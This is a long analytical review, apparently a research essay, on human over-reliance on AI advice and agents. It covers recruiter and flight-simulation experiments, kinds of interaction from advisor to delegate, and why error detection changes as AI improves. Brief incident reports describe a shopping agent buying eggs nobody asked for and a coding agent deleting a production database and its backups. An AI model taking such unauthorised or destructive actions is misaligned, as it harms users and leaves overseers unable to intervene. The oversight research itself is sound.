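The researchers designed the advice to be almost always wrong. They chose details that online text seldom mentions and a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that rarely got them right. In four of the experiments, including all those behind the headline figures, participants saw answers drawn at random from a fixed set of 18, three for each question. By the researchers' answer key, 16 of the 18 are wrong, one is acceptable and one is partly right. Anyone who always copied the advice would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%, which is close to the participants' 9%.

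With a more accurate AI, the same reliance would raise people's scores instead of lowering them. Suppose participants took the AI's answer on some share of the questions and did as well on the rest as unaided people, who scored 27.5%. If the AI was right once in 18 times, participants must have taken its answer 83% of the time to score 9.2%. In the sample answers that Marcoccia and colleagues published, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six questions right. At that accuracy, people who relied on the AI just as often would score about 74%. With an AI that was right 97% of the time, they would score about 85%. Under these assumptions, relying on the AI raises scores whenever it is right more often than unaided people are.

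The confidence result would also look different with a more capable AI. Participants with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, which was far too high because nearly all their answers were wrong. The same rating would have been about right if 74% of their answers had been correct.

With a more accurate AI, it would also make sense for people to stop answering "I don't know". Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Copying the experiment's AI would lose them about 9 cents a question, so declining was much better. Copying a 97%-accurate AI would earn them about 9 cents a question, so copying would be better than declining.

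This projection assumes that people would follow a better AI just as often, which nobody has tested on these questions. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational, and they used bad advice so that following it could not be sensible. They also say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers would decline as much if the advice were usually right.

Their experiments still show over-reliance in the strict sense. People with AI gave fewer right answers than people without it, so some must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right. This was avoidable. When money was at stake in one experiment, participants asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. With a 97%-accurate AI, the same over-reliance would lower accuracy by about 23 percentage points on the few questions the AI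 got wrong, but by only 0.7 points across all questions. Whether that is tolerable depends on how serious those few errors are.

### What average accuracy leaves out

The checking inequality assumes that every wrong answer does equal harm, which is why the stakes don't matter at 97% accuracy. In many jobs, missing an AI's error does far more harm than overriding a right answer. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of a health worker who acts on an incorrect answer and administers the wrong dose, and notes that being conservative is usually safe. If a false override still does 20 units of harm but the average missed error does more than about 131, checking the 97%-accurate AI is worthwhile. A few disasters can raise the average that far. If 29 of every 30 errors do 20 units of harm and the other does 10,000, accuracy is still 97%, but the average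 error does about 353 units of harm and a check is worth about +3.3 instead of −1.67.

Average accuracy also hides differences between cases. An AI that is right 97% of the time overall could be right 99.4% of the time on nine-tenths of its cases and 75% of the time on the rest. The reviewer in the example should then check only the less reliable tenth, provided she can tell which cases those are. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that this information helps. Its AIs were all right 66% of the time, but they differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more the person and AI together outperformed whichever of them was better alone.

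Today's AI is still not highly accurate at everything. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) assembled 3,957 items from six fields relevant to safety, and AI alone was right on only 65.3% of them, about the level in many of the older experiments. On 12.7% of all items, the AI was wrong but committees of people working without AI were right. These items made up more than a third of the AI's errors. Choosing the right answer whenever either the AI or the committee had it would therefore give 78% accuracy, though the methods tested did not consistently improve accuracy. For tasks like these, an experiment with a 65%-accurate AI is still realistic.

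As with Dell'Acqua's recruiter, a check that isn't worth the worker's effort may still be worth it to the employer. If the worker loses 20 from an error and her employer loses 200, checking the 97%-accurate AI with no false overrides is worth −0.7 to her and +2 to the employer. Huang and colleagues prove that small differences in how well workers can verify AI output can determine whether they check it, so AI access may improve one worker's output and worsen that of a slightly less able colleague.

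Applying the inequality also requires numbers that people seldom have. Participants in *To Err Is AI!* misjudged a by more than 20 percentage points. Brief use of an AI is a poor way to estimate a, because an AI that is right 90% of the time will give 20 right answers in a row about one time in eight. A person is even less likely to learn her own d, because an error she misses looks to her like a right answer. She learns f only if somebody later shows her that the AI was right. An employer could estimate all three by giving staff cases with known answers, but the estimates might not hold for the next model, since its errors may be harder to spot and staff may be less willing to overrule it.

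## The view that findings belong to the kind of interaction

A third view puts less weight on the AI's accuracy and more on what the person does while the AI works. Someone who reads a recommendation and then decides has a different job from someone who is told the work is finished, and that would still be true if the AI were twice as accurate. Supporters of this view want researchers to sort findings by how people and AI work together, because companies replace models within months while the basic ways of working together last much longer. On this view, a 2020 experiment on AI advice may still be a fair guide to AI advice today, but a poor guide to an AI that issues refunds by itself.

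The idea predates language models. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied similar reasoning to 695 publicly documented incidents with chatbots and other AI systems. They concluded that what a person can see, stop and undo when a system fails depends critically on how the system is set up, as well as on the model. In one incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If Operator had only been able to report back, it would have returned a list instead of buying the eggs.

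### Four kinds of interaction

A simple grouping divides interactions with AI into four kinds, which differ in five features. An advisor recommends an answer, and the person decides each case. Autocomplete proposes the next piece inside the work the person is making. An agent carries out a task in many steps, which the person can watch, approve or interrupt. A delegate takes over a whole task, and the person sees at most the result.

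| | Advisor | Autocomplete | Agent | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | Person or AI | Person starts, AI continues | Person sets a goal, AI takes the steps | AI, often under a standing instruction |
| Work between checks | One decision | A few words or lines | Several steps | A whole task, or many |
| What the person sees | The case and the recommendation | The proposed text in its place | A plan, a log or a request for approval | The result at most |
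| Whether the act can be undone | Nothing has happened yet | Easily, until the work goes out | Some steps cannot | Often only by repairing the damage |
| What accepting costs | About as much effort as refusing | One keystroke | One click | Nothing, since nobody asks |

This is a working grouping, not an established taxonomy. The nearest published match is *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), which asked 121 people which AI advisors they would consult, allow to draft a message, or allow to act for them.

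A hypothetical billing error shows how the kinds of interaction differ. A customer complains that his phone company charged him $80 twice in June. The AI identifies the duplicate charge and decides on an $80 refund, but it misses a note that a clerk already credited him last week, so the refund would pay him twice. The model and its mistake are the same in all four cases.

When the AI is an advisor, the clerk has the account open and sees a recommendation to refund $80. No money moves until she decides. She can find the note on the account if she looks, and refusing the refund takes no more effort than granting it.

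With autocomplete, she writes the reply to the customer herself. When she types an apology, the AI offers to finish the sentence with a promise of an $80 refund. Pressing one key is quicker than writing her own ending, and the note is in a different window. She can delete the promise before she sends the email, but once she accepts it, it looks like the rest of her text.

With an agent, she asks the AI to resolve the complaint. It searches the account, corrects the ledger, drafts an email and asks her to approve the payment. She can approve with one click, but to check the work she has to read back through the steps to see what the AI looked at and what it missed. She can reverse the ledger entry but not a sent email.

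When the AI is a delegate, the company sends it every billing complaint, and the clerk sees a weekly count of closed cases. To correct the mistake, someone would have to find it in an audit and ask the customer to return the money.

The effort of accepting AI output matters mainly relative to the effort of checking it. Microsoft (2024) notes that evaluating a whole email draft, code snippet or travel plan takes more mental effort than reviewing autocomplete suggestions, and that this may put people off checking. Accepting a draft can still take a single click, so the difference tends to grow as the AI does more work at a time.

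Over-reliance also becomes harder to define when the AI does the task instead of advising on it, because the standard definitions, including the one Raees and Papangelis use, refer to accepting or rejecting advice. If nobody inspects the AI's work, the acceptance rate on errors is 100%, however careful the clerk would have been. If anyone over-relies in that case, it is whoever chose to hand over the complaints or decided not to audit how they were handled.

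### How published schemes divide the same ground

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graduated scales of automation to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. Parasuraman and colleagues refined the idea by separating four stages that can each have their own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A tool that only highlights the two $80 charges automates less than one that recommends a refund, although both are advisors in the fourfold grouping.

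In *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2025) worked from experiments instead of theory. They reviewed 105 articles published up to June 2023 and sorted the 131 interaction sequences they found into seven overlapping patterns. In 67 sequences, people saw the AI's answer together with the case. In 28, they gave their own answer first. In 25, they had to request some or all of the help, and in 16 the AI offered only indirect help, such as a risk score. People could adjust the AI's output in nine sequences and went through a guided dialogue with it in six. Only nine involved delegation, and in some of those the AI handed cases to the person.

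The review covered only decision tasks, so it would have missed most work on autocomplete, but it still shows how lopsided the evidence was. If findings are specific to the kind of interaction studied, most of the large literature on AI-assisted decisions applies only to AI advisors.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. They illustrate each level with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and keep the model, its tools and its environment the same. As an operator, the user plans the work and calls on the AI for help. As a collaborator, she shares the work and can take over the AI's part at any time. As a consultant, she gives feedback but may have no way to take over. As an approver, she hears from the AI only when it needs a password, a decision on a consequential action or help with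 a step it can't complete. As an observer, she can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

Wang and colleagues use only two bands, one in which the person takes part in each contribution the AI makes and one in which the AI works alone between the points where the person is involved. The schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Working grouping | Gomez and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
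|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Most of the seven patterns | Operator | Low autonomy |
| Autocomplete | No close match | Operator | Low autonomy |
| Agent | No close match | Collaborator, consultant or approver | Low or high autonomy |
| Delegate | Delegation | Observer | High autonomy |

The schemes divide interactions differently because they serve different purposes. Feng and colleagues want to help developers limit what agents do, so they distinguish three roles within what the fourfold grouping calls an agent, and put code completion and on-request summaries together at the lowest level. Someone studying over-reliance might want to separate those two, since a suggestion that appears mid-sentence could affect a user very differently from a summary she asked for. van Berkel, Skov and Kjeldskov (2021), in *Human-AI Interaction*, sort interactions by timing, as intermittent, continuous or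 proactive. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) uses automation, augmentation and collaboration, and found little guidance on when to prefer collaboration to augmentation. Gomez and colleagues complain that the field has no common vocabulary, which makes it hard to combine findings across studies.

### Does the kind predict over-reliance?

Sorting findings by kind of interaction is useful only if results differ more between kinds than within them. One experiment suggests that the arrangement can matter a great deal even when the AI stays the same. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 46 of which it got right and 76 wrong. People who saw the AI's top two answers did much better than unaided people on the 46 but no better on the 76, where they adopted wrong AI answers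 more often than not. Some of these people might have been wrong without the AI. People who answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the AI's answers, did not show this pattern. This arrangement fits none of the four kinds, however, because people supplied parts of the solution instead of judging or supervising the AI's work.

Results can also vary widely within one kind of interaction. The radiologists and endoscopists described earlier both used advisors, yet the endoscopists gave up right answers for wrong advice four times as often. Someone who knew only that both groups worked with an advisor could not have predicted that gap.

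The incident data suggest that the kind of interaction may predict whether people can act on an error better than it predicts whether they notice one. All 12 failure types that Wang and colleagues identified occurred at both low and high autonomy. Failures that went undetected before affecting later actions or other people appeared in 25% of the 453 low-autonomy incidents and 16% of the 242 high-autonomy ones. Failures that people could see but had no real chance to stop appeared in 1% of low-autonomy incidents and 22% of high-autonomy ones. In a low-autonomy case, Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented references. The firm could have checked them before delivery, but an outside academic spotted them after publication. In a high-autonomy case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds,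 too quickly for even an attentive user to intervene.

These percentages are based on what journalists and others reported, so they don't measure how often failures happen. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the high-autonomy incidents come mostly from the later years of a decade in which AI became much more capable. Comparing kinds of interaction therefore partly means comparing older systems with newer ones, a confusion that sorting by kind was supposed to remove.

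In research on industrial automation, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which is another reason for caution. More autonomy also does not always make people more willing to rely on AI. In Park and colleagues' study, people refused every AI advisor in 12% of choices when the AI would be consulted and in 38% when it would be allowed to act. Those tasks were hypothetical, and people who are wary of handing over a task might still check very little once they have done so.

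### When better models change the kind

The most serious objection is that the kind of interaction changes as models improve. A clerk might use a weak AI only for recommendations, let a better one issue refunds with her approval, and eventually stop checking them. A finding about AI advisors could then remain true while applying to less and less of what people do with AI.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, because a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. But the test they propose for assigning autonomy levels depends on capability. An evaluator runs the agent without help, then increases user involvement until the agent's success rate reaches a chosen threshold. The least involvement needed to reach the threshold determines the level. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a billing agent resolves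 70% of complaints alone, 84% with approvals and 93% with consultation, which puts it at the consultant level. If a new model resolves 92% alone, the same product moves to the observer level although nobody has redesigned it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another scheme, by Morris and colleagues, in which higher levels of autonomy become available as AI becomes more general and capable.

Capability and autonomy rose together in usage data from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025 the agent's success rate on internal users' most challenging tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction, because they checked its work less, or both. Anthropic also reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site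 GitHub with signs of coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that people give it more autonomy as they gain experience. It attributes the steady rise in autonomy to growing trust and more ambitious tasks, as well as to improvements in the product.

People can also drift from one kind of interaction to another without changing any setting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. They are nominally supervising an agent but are in effect delegating to it. Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier, a separate automated check, screens actions so that the user has fewer to approve. Anthropic made this mode the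 default for new sessions on several plans from August 14, 2026, but left it optional for enterprise customers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Two programmers using the same model on the same day could therefore work under different arrangements because their employers bought different plans.

Some researchers doubt that fixed categories suit human-AI interaction. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) treats interactions as adaptive relationships in which the AI's role can shift with the situation. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 papers and criticises earlier frameworks for treating human-AI teams as static when their roles keep evolving. A single billing product, for example, might recommend a refund, complete a sentence and send a payment within five minutes.

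Defenders of this view can handle mixed products by classifying each act instead of each product. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they coded the role people held at the moment of failure, regardless of the product's usual mode. Defenders can answer the larger objection by arguing that movement between kinds of interaction is itself an effect of better AI, and that researchers should measure it. Without separate categories, researchers could not tell a person who checks advice less carefully from one who has stopped asking for it.

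The billing department example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the department handles 1,000 complaints, and clerks accept 40% of the errors in the AI's advice. Nobody inspects delegated cases, so every error in them gets through. A new model halves the error rate, and the department responds by delegating 600 cases instead of 100.

| | Older AI | Newer AI, same division of work | Newer AI, more delegation |
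|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with advice | 900 | 900 | 400 |
| Delegated cases | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| AI error rate | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Errors accepted as advice | 36 | 18 | 8 |
| Errors in delegated cases | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| All accepted errors | 46 | 23 | 38 |
| Overall acceptance rate on errors | 46% | 46% | 76% |

If w is the share of cases that clerks decide with advice and a is their acceptance rate on errors in those cases, the overall rate is

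wa + (1 − w)

The share of AI errors that get through rises from 46% (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1) to 76% (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6), although the clerks are just as careful with the advice they still receive. Researchers who studied only advice would measure 40% both times and miss the change. Researchers who surveyed the whole department would see the increase and might attribute it to complacency. Delegating the extra 500 cases lets through 15 more errors than the old division of work would have, or about one for every 33 cases that clerks no longer check. Whether this is worse overall depends on how much harm the errors do and how many correct answers the clerks would have wrongly changed.

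The calculation assumes that a stays at 40% when the mix changes, which may be the weakest part of the reply. Clerks would probably delegate routine double charges first and keep the disputed contracts, where mistakes are harder to spot. Their acceptance rate on advice could then rise because the cases are harder, even if the screen, the procedure and the clerks stay the same. Researchers would have to compare similar cases before and after the change to know whether the old finding about advisors still held.

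## Whether people check less as accuracy rises

The view that better AI makes over-reliance worse assumes that people check a system less when it is right more often. Researchers have tested this by giving people systems of different reliability and recording how much they check and how many failures they catch. Even if people check less, they miss more errors overall only if the share they miss grows by a larger factor than the number of errors falls.

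### Experiments with automated monitoring

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people in four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability caught far fewer of the routine's failures than people with switching reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was.

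Whether reliability was steady or changing seems to have mattered much more than how high it was. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 people in the same kind of simulation. The high-reliability routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block (87.5%), and the low-reliability one caught nine (56.25%). People whose routine kept changing in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of its failures, while those with a steady routine stayed well below that. Among people with a steady routine, there was no significant difference between the high and low levels, though with 24 people in four subgroups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, people grew lax even with a routine that missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes.

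Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, also found that the level of reliability had little effect. Their 96 participants watched several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They caught about the same share of failures on each, and eye tracking showed they spread their attention roughly equally. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people trust such a system as a whole. If so, we can't infer from this experiment what would happen if every display became more reliable at once.

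Pooled results show a clearer effect. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined 22 studies in which people did one task by hand while an imperfect alarm helped them with another. Someone who hears an alarm can act on it at once, ignore it, or look at other information first. For each percentage-point increase in the share of alarms that were genuine, people acted without looking about 0.74 percentage points more often and looked first about 0.52 points less often. They went from mostly checking alarms to mostly following them when about 70% were genuine. The evidence on checking is thin, though, because only three of the papers reported how often people checked alarms, and only two reported how often they checked when the alarm stayed silent.

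The switch at 70% is close to a threshold that Wickens and Dixon proposed in a 2007 meta-analysis. As Schuler summarises it, an aid's benefits outweighed the harm from its errors only when it was right more than about 70% of the time. Operators thus seem to stop checking an aid at about the point where it becomes worth having. Schuler also gives a rule for when to check. If the burden of a check equals half the value of a right response, and all mistakes are equally bad, an operator should check only when between 25% and 75% of alarms are genuine. By that standard, it is sensible to check less as alarms improve.

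However, people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Such over-reliance should become less common as systems improve.

### The recruiter experiment

The best-known test with AI advice is the field experiment that Dell'Acqua ran alongside the model described earlier. He hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each at their usual hourly rates, which averaged about $40. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

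Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of 45 or 46. One group had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that reported the true answer. Software engineers had built the two imperfect algorithms for an earlier experiment. Recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their AI, and after each of these twelve they learned whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

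The figures below add the estimated effect of each AI to the average of the group without AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on a 1–10 scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

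The difference in time is the firmest result. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, and time did not fall further when the AI was perfect. So the worse AI may have slowed people down, rather than the better one making them less attentive. The number of clicks to open sections of the application did not differ significantly between the two imperfect AIs, so recruiters with the better AI apparently looked at about as much information but spent less time thinking about it.

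The result for accuracy is weaker. The group with the worse AI made the right decision one percentage point more often, a gap that would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). The 1–10 scale combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, from 1 for an extremely confident wrong answer to 10 for an extremely confident right one. The p-value on this scale was 0.06, or 0.05 with extra controls. A group can score higher on this scale without making more right decisions, by being surer of its right answers or less sure of its wrong ones. Dell'Acqua registered both measures in advance.

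Later accounts make the finding sound stronger than this. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking". Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI, but in Dell'Acqua's results they did slightly better.

### Collins's rereading

In *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with the better AI were right about 74% of the time, while the AI alone was right 85% of the time. The recruiters would have gained about 11 percentage points by accepting every recommendation. Collins concludes that they intervened too much, and that removing them would be better for a simple prediction task like this one.

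Both readings can be right, because less careful checking and harmful overrides can happen in the same group. Each decision was a yes or a no, so overriding a right recommendation always produced a wrong decision, and overriding a wrong one always produced a right decision. If g is the share of recommendations that recruiters followed, a the AI's accuracy and h theirs, the share of all cases in which they followed a wrong recommendation is

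(g + 1 − a − h) / 2

For the AI with 85% accuracy, this gives (0.74 + 1 − 0.85 − 0.744) / 2, or about 7%. The other outcomes can be calculated from the same totals.

| Per 100 applications | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | 52 | 67 | 85 |
| Right advice, overridden | 23 | 18 | 15 |
| Wrong advice, followed | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong advice, overridden | 24 | 8 | 0 |

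On these estimates, recruiters accepted about 5% of the worse AI's errors and nearly half of the better AI's, which fits Dell'Acqua's account of people relaxing. But with the better AI they overrode 18 right recommendations while correcting eight wrong ones, which is Collins's point. With the worse AI, helpful and harmful overrides cancelled out. Recruiters with the perfect AI overrode it 15% of the time, although they had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases. In that group, the more experienced recruiters gained 11 points over working alone, compared with 17 for the less experienced. Dell'Acqua suggests that experienced recruiters tended to think more independently, which helped with the 75%-accurate AI but hurt with the perfect one.

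The estimates are rough, since the accuracies are approximate and the other figures come from regressions. The 53% figure is also oddly low, because two people who judged independently and were each right three times in four would agree on about 63% of candidates. Perhaps recruiters distrusted the worse AI so much that they went against it. The AI may also have failed on candidates whom people find easy to judge, in which case recruiters may have caught more of its errors.

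Another problem is that the instructions praised the better AI more strongly. Recruiters with the 85% AI read that it was right in the "vast majority" of cases, that it had been performing "very well", that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates it selected, and that it had made "a few mistakes" on close calls. For the 75% AI, the phrases were "large majority", "well", "pleased" and "some mistakes". Collins points out that any of these phrases could have changed how hard people worked, and doubts that the percentages did. He expects the differences in time and effort to replicate but not the difference in accuracy.

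Practice probably did little to correct the impression the instructions gave. In the eight practice rounds with AI, the 85% AI would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the 75% AI would make two, so many recruiters could not have used that experience to tell them apart. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people work less carefully with an AI that somebody has praised more highly, but weaker evidence that greater accuracy itself has this effect. An organisation that installs a new model may well praise it too, but it could describe the model more cautiously without making it less accurate.

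### What moves reliance when people see the errors

Anthis and colleagues let people see an AI's errors instead of relying mainly on a description. In their diagram experiment, described earlier, 577 participants saw a tool fail on 10%, 30% or 50% of tasks and then bid to use it. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. With this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think using the tool is worth.

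Participants relied less on tools that made more errors, but only modestly less. Each success paid 50 cents, so a tool that works 90% of the time is worth 45 cents per attempt and one that works 50% of the time is worth 25. Despite this 20-cent difference, average bids fell by only six cents, from 27 for the best tool to 21 for the worst. Participants bid far too little for the best tool if they expected it to work as well for them as it had in the demonstration, but they may not have expected that because they had to write their own prompts.

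Anthis and colleagues also predicted that failures on easy diagrams would put people off more than failures on hard ones, and that this gap would widen after several failures. They found no clear sign of either effect. An exploratory analysis suggested that difficulty might matter to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

People may use a tool more without checking it less. But if checking responded to accuracy as weakly as the bids did, a large drop in errors would bring only a small drop in checking, and fewer errors would get through.

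### Whether checking falls faster than errors

Research on visual search covers a much wider range of frequencies. People who look for rare things, such as tumours on scans or weapons in luggage, miss a larger share of them than people who look for common things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained people among those affected, including radiologists and airport security officers, as well as drivers who overlook road hazards when these become rare.

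The total number of missed targets fell by 92%, because targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose only fourfold. If reviewers of AI output behaved like these searchers, they would miss a larger share of a better AI's errors but far fewer errors overall.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the rare-target findings to AI review and argues that very accurate output can take more effort to verify because its errors are so hard to catch. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because a baggage screener has to look at every bag, while someone who uses AI can stop checking altogether. Part of the rare-target effect may also come from habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that searchers sometimes get so used to answering "no" that they do so before they have finished looking. Someone reading a long AI draft doesn't give the same response over and over, though repeatedly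 clicking "approve" may be similar.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* used a task closer to AI review. Participants looked for target letters in images on which a mock AI had drawn boxes, and the experimenters varied how often the boxes were right. When the AI was poor, people who recognised this searched thoroughly, while those who overestimated it missed many targets. As accuracy rose, people more often accepted a box drawn around the wrong letter, apparently because they no longer looked closely at what was inside. They still became faster and more accurate overall, because they met fewer errors.

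Schuler's figures for alarms suggest the same. Suppose people act on half of all alarms without checking when 70% are genuine. At the rate he estimates, they would act on about 65% without checking when 90% are genuine. If they check false alarms as often as genuine ones, the number of false alarms they act on without checking would fall from 15 to about 6.5 in every 100 alarms.

The recruiter experiment may be an exception. On the estimates above, the better AI made 15 errors per 100 applications instead of 25, but recruiters accepted about seven of them instead of one. If that is right, careless checking more than offset the AI's improvement, at least for this kind of mistake. Recruiters also turned fewer correct recommendations into errors, 18 instead of 23, so total accuracy barely changed. But the estimate depends on the strange 53% figure and on instructions that praised one AI more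 than the other, so it is a weak basis for a general rule.

All these comparisons keep the number of cases the same. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency whose error rate halves while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications it receives. Harmful approvals then rise by half, even though reviews are more accurate. The same could happen to a programmer who has AI write three times as much code. The error rate per case would not show this increase, and it would be a mistake to blame it on less careful checking.

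### Systems that almost never fail

Most of these experiments used systems that failed often. The lowest error rates were 15% for the imperfect AIs in the recruiter experiment, 12.5% in the 1992 flight simulation, 10% in the diagram experiment and 5% in the 2019 study of several displays. Present-day AI fails at least this often at some tasks, including the safety-related questions described earlier. For tasks that AI gets wrong in at most 1% of cases, most of the evidence comes from systems that erred more often.

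Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which an alarm's silence correctly indicated safety either 98% or 93% of the time. People trusted the silence without checking about 25% less often in the 93% condition. The share of genuine alarms had to fall from 90% to 70% to produce a similar change in how people responded to alarms. So small differences in reliability can still affect checking when failures are already rare, particularly if a failure means that a danger goes unnoticed.

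In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The system failed only twice, missing one target and raising one false alarm. Only 34% of participants noticed the missed target, and 67% noticed the false alarm. Those who didn't notice a failure came to trust the system more, while those who noticed one trusted it less. An unnoticed error can therefore make the next one harder to catch, because the operator counts it as a success.

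Checking may fall further over time. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) had people monitor a simulated aircraft display while flying by hand. Their monitoring of highly reliable systems got worse as they gained experience, and those who reported more trust monitored less well. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for about an hour, and the participants in the diagram experiment saw ten examples. If vigilance takes weeks to decline, short experiments will underestimate how much checking falls.

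Despite the low detection rate, the near-perfect system may still have let through fewer errors than a worse one would have. About two-thirds of participants overlooked the one target it missed, an average of 0.66 undetected targets per person. If a system missed ten targets and people caught 90% of them, one would still go undetected. Whether the near-perfect system is safer depends on how much harm its rare failures do. Foroughi and colleagues did not test a less reliable system, so they could not show how many of the same failures people would have caught if they had expected more of them.

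## Whether people can catch the errors that remain

People may catch a smaller share of an AI's errors after it improves, even if they check just as carefully. This happens when the improvement mostly removes errors that are easy to see, so a larger share of the remaining errors is hard to see.

### How the mix of errors changes detection

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 100 contract summaries written by an AI. The old system makes 30 errors. Twenty are obvious, such as naming the wrong company, and she catches 90% of them. Ten are subtle, such as giving the notice period from an earlier draft, and she catches 20%. The new system makes five subtle errors and no obvious ones, and she reads its summaries as carefully as before.

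| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors caught | 18 of 20 | none to catch |
| Subtle errors caught | 2 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
| All errors caught | 20 of 30 | 1 of 5 |
| Detection rate | 67% | 20% |
| Missed errors | 10 | 4 |

If p is the share of errors that are obvious, her detection rate is 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p). The rate falls because p drops from two-thirds to zero. Someone who saw only the two detection rates could easily conclude that she had become complacent, although she now misses fewer errors.

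An experiment could separate the two explanations by seeding the same errors in both systems' work. If only the mix of errors has changed, reviewers should catch nine of ten obvious errors and two of ten subtle ones, whichever system they believe they are checking. If they have grown complacent, they should catch fewer with the new system, perhaps six obvious errors and one subtle one. Seeding is necessary because the new system makes no obvious errors of its own. But 20 seeded errors in 100 summaries would make the new system look about as bad as the old one, and reviewers might become alert again. A better design would give each reviewer one or two seeded errors late in the session and use more reviewers. Reading times would add direct evidence of how much they check.

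The recruiter experiment in the previous section did not match errors in this way. Its two algorithms may have made errors on different candidates, so recruiters may have accepted more of the better AI's errors partly because those errors were harder to spot.

*Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tracked how people improved at anticipating a translation system's mistakes. They learned quickly from incomplete or unnatural output and from errors that involved similar sounds or noisy speech. Errors related to the topic were the hardest to detect and learn from. A more fluent system would therefore remove one of the cues users learn from most easily, even if it misunderstood the topic just as often.

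### When an update moves the errors

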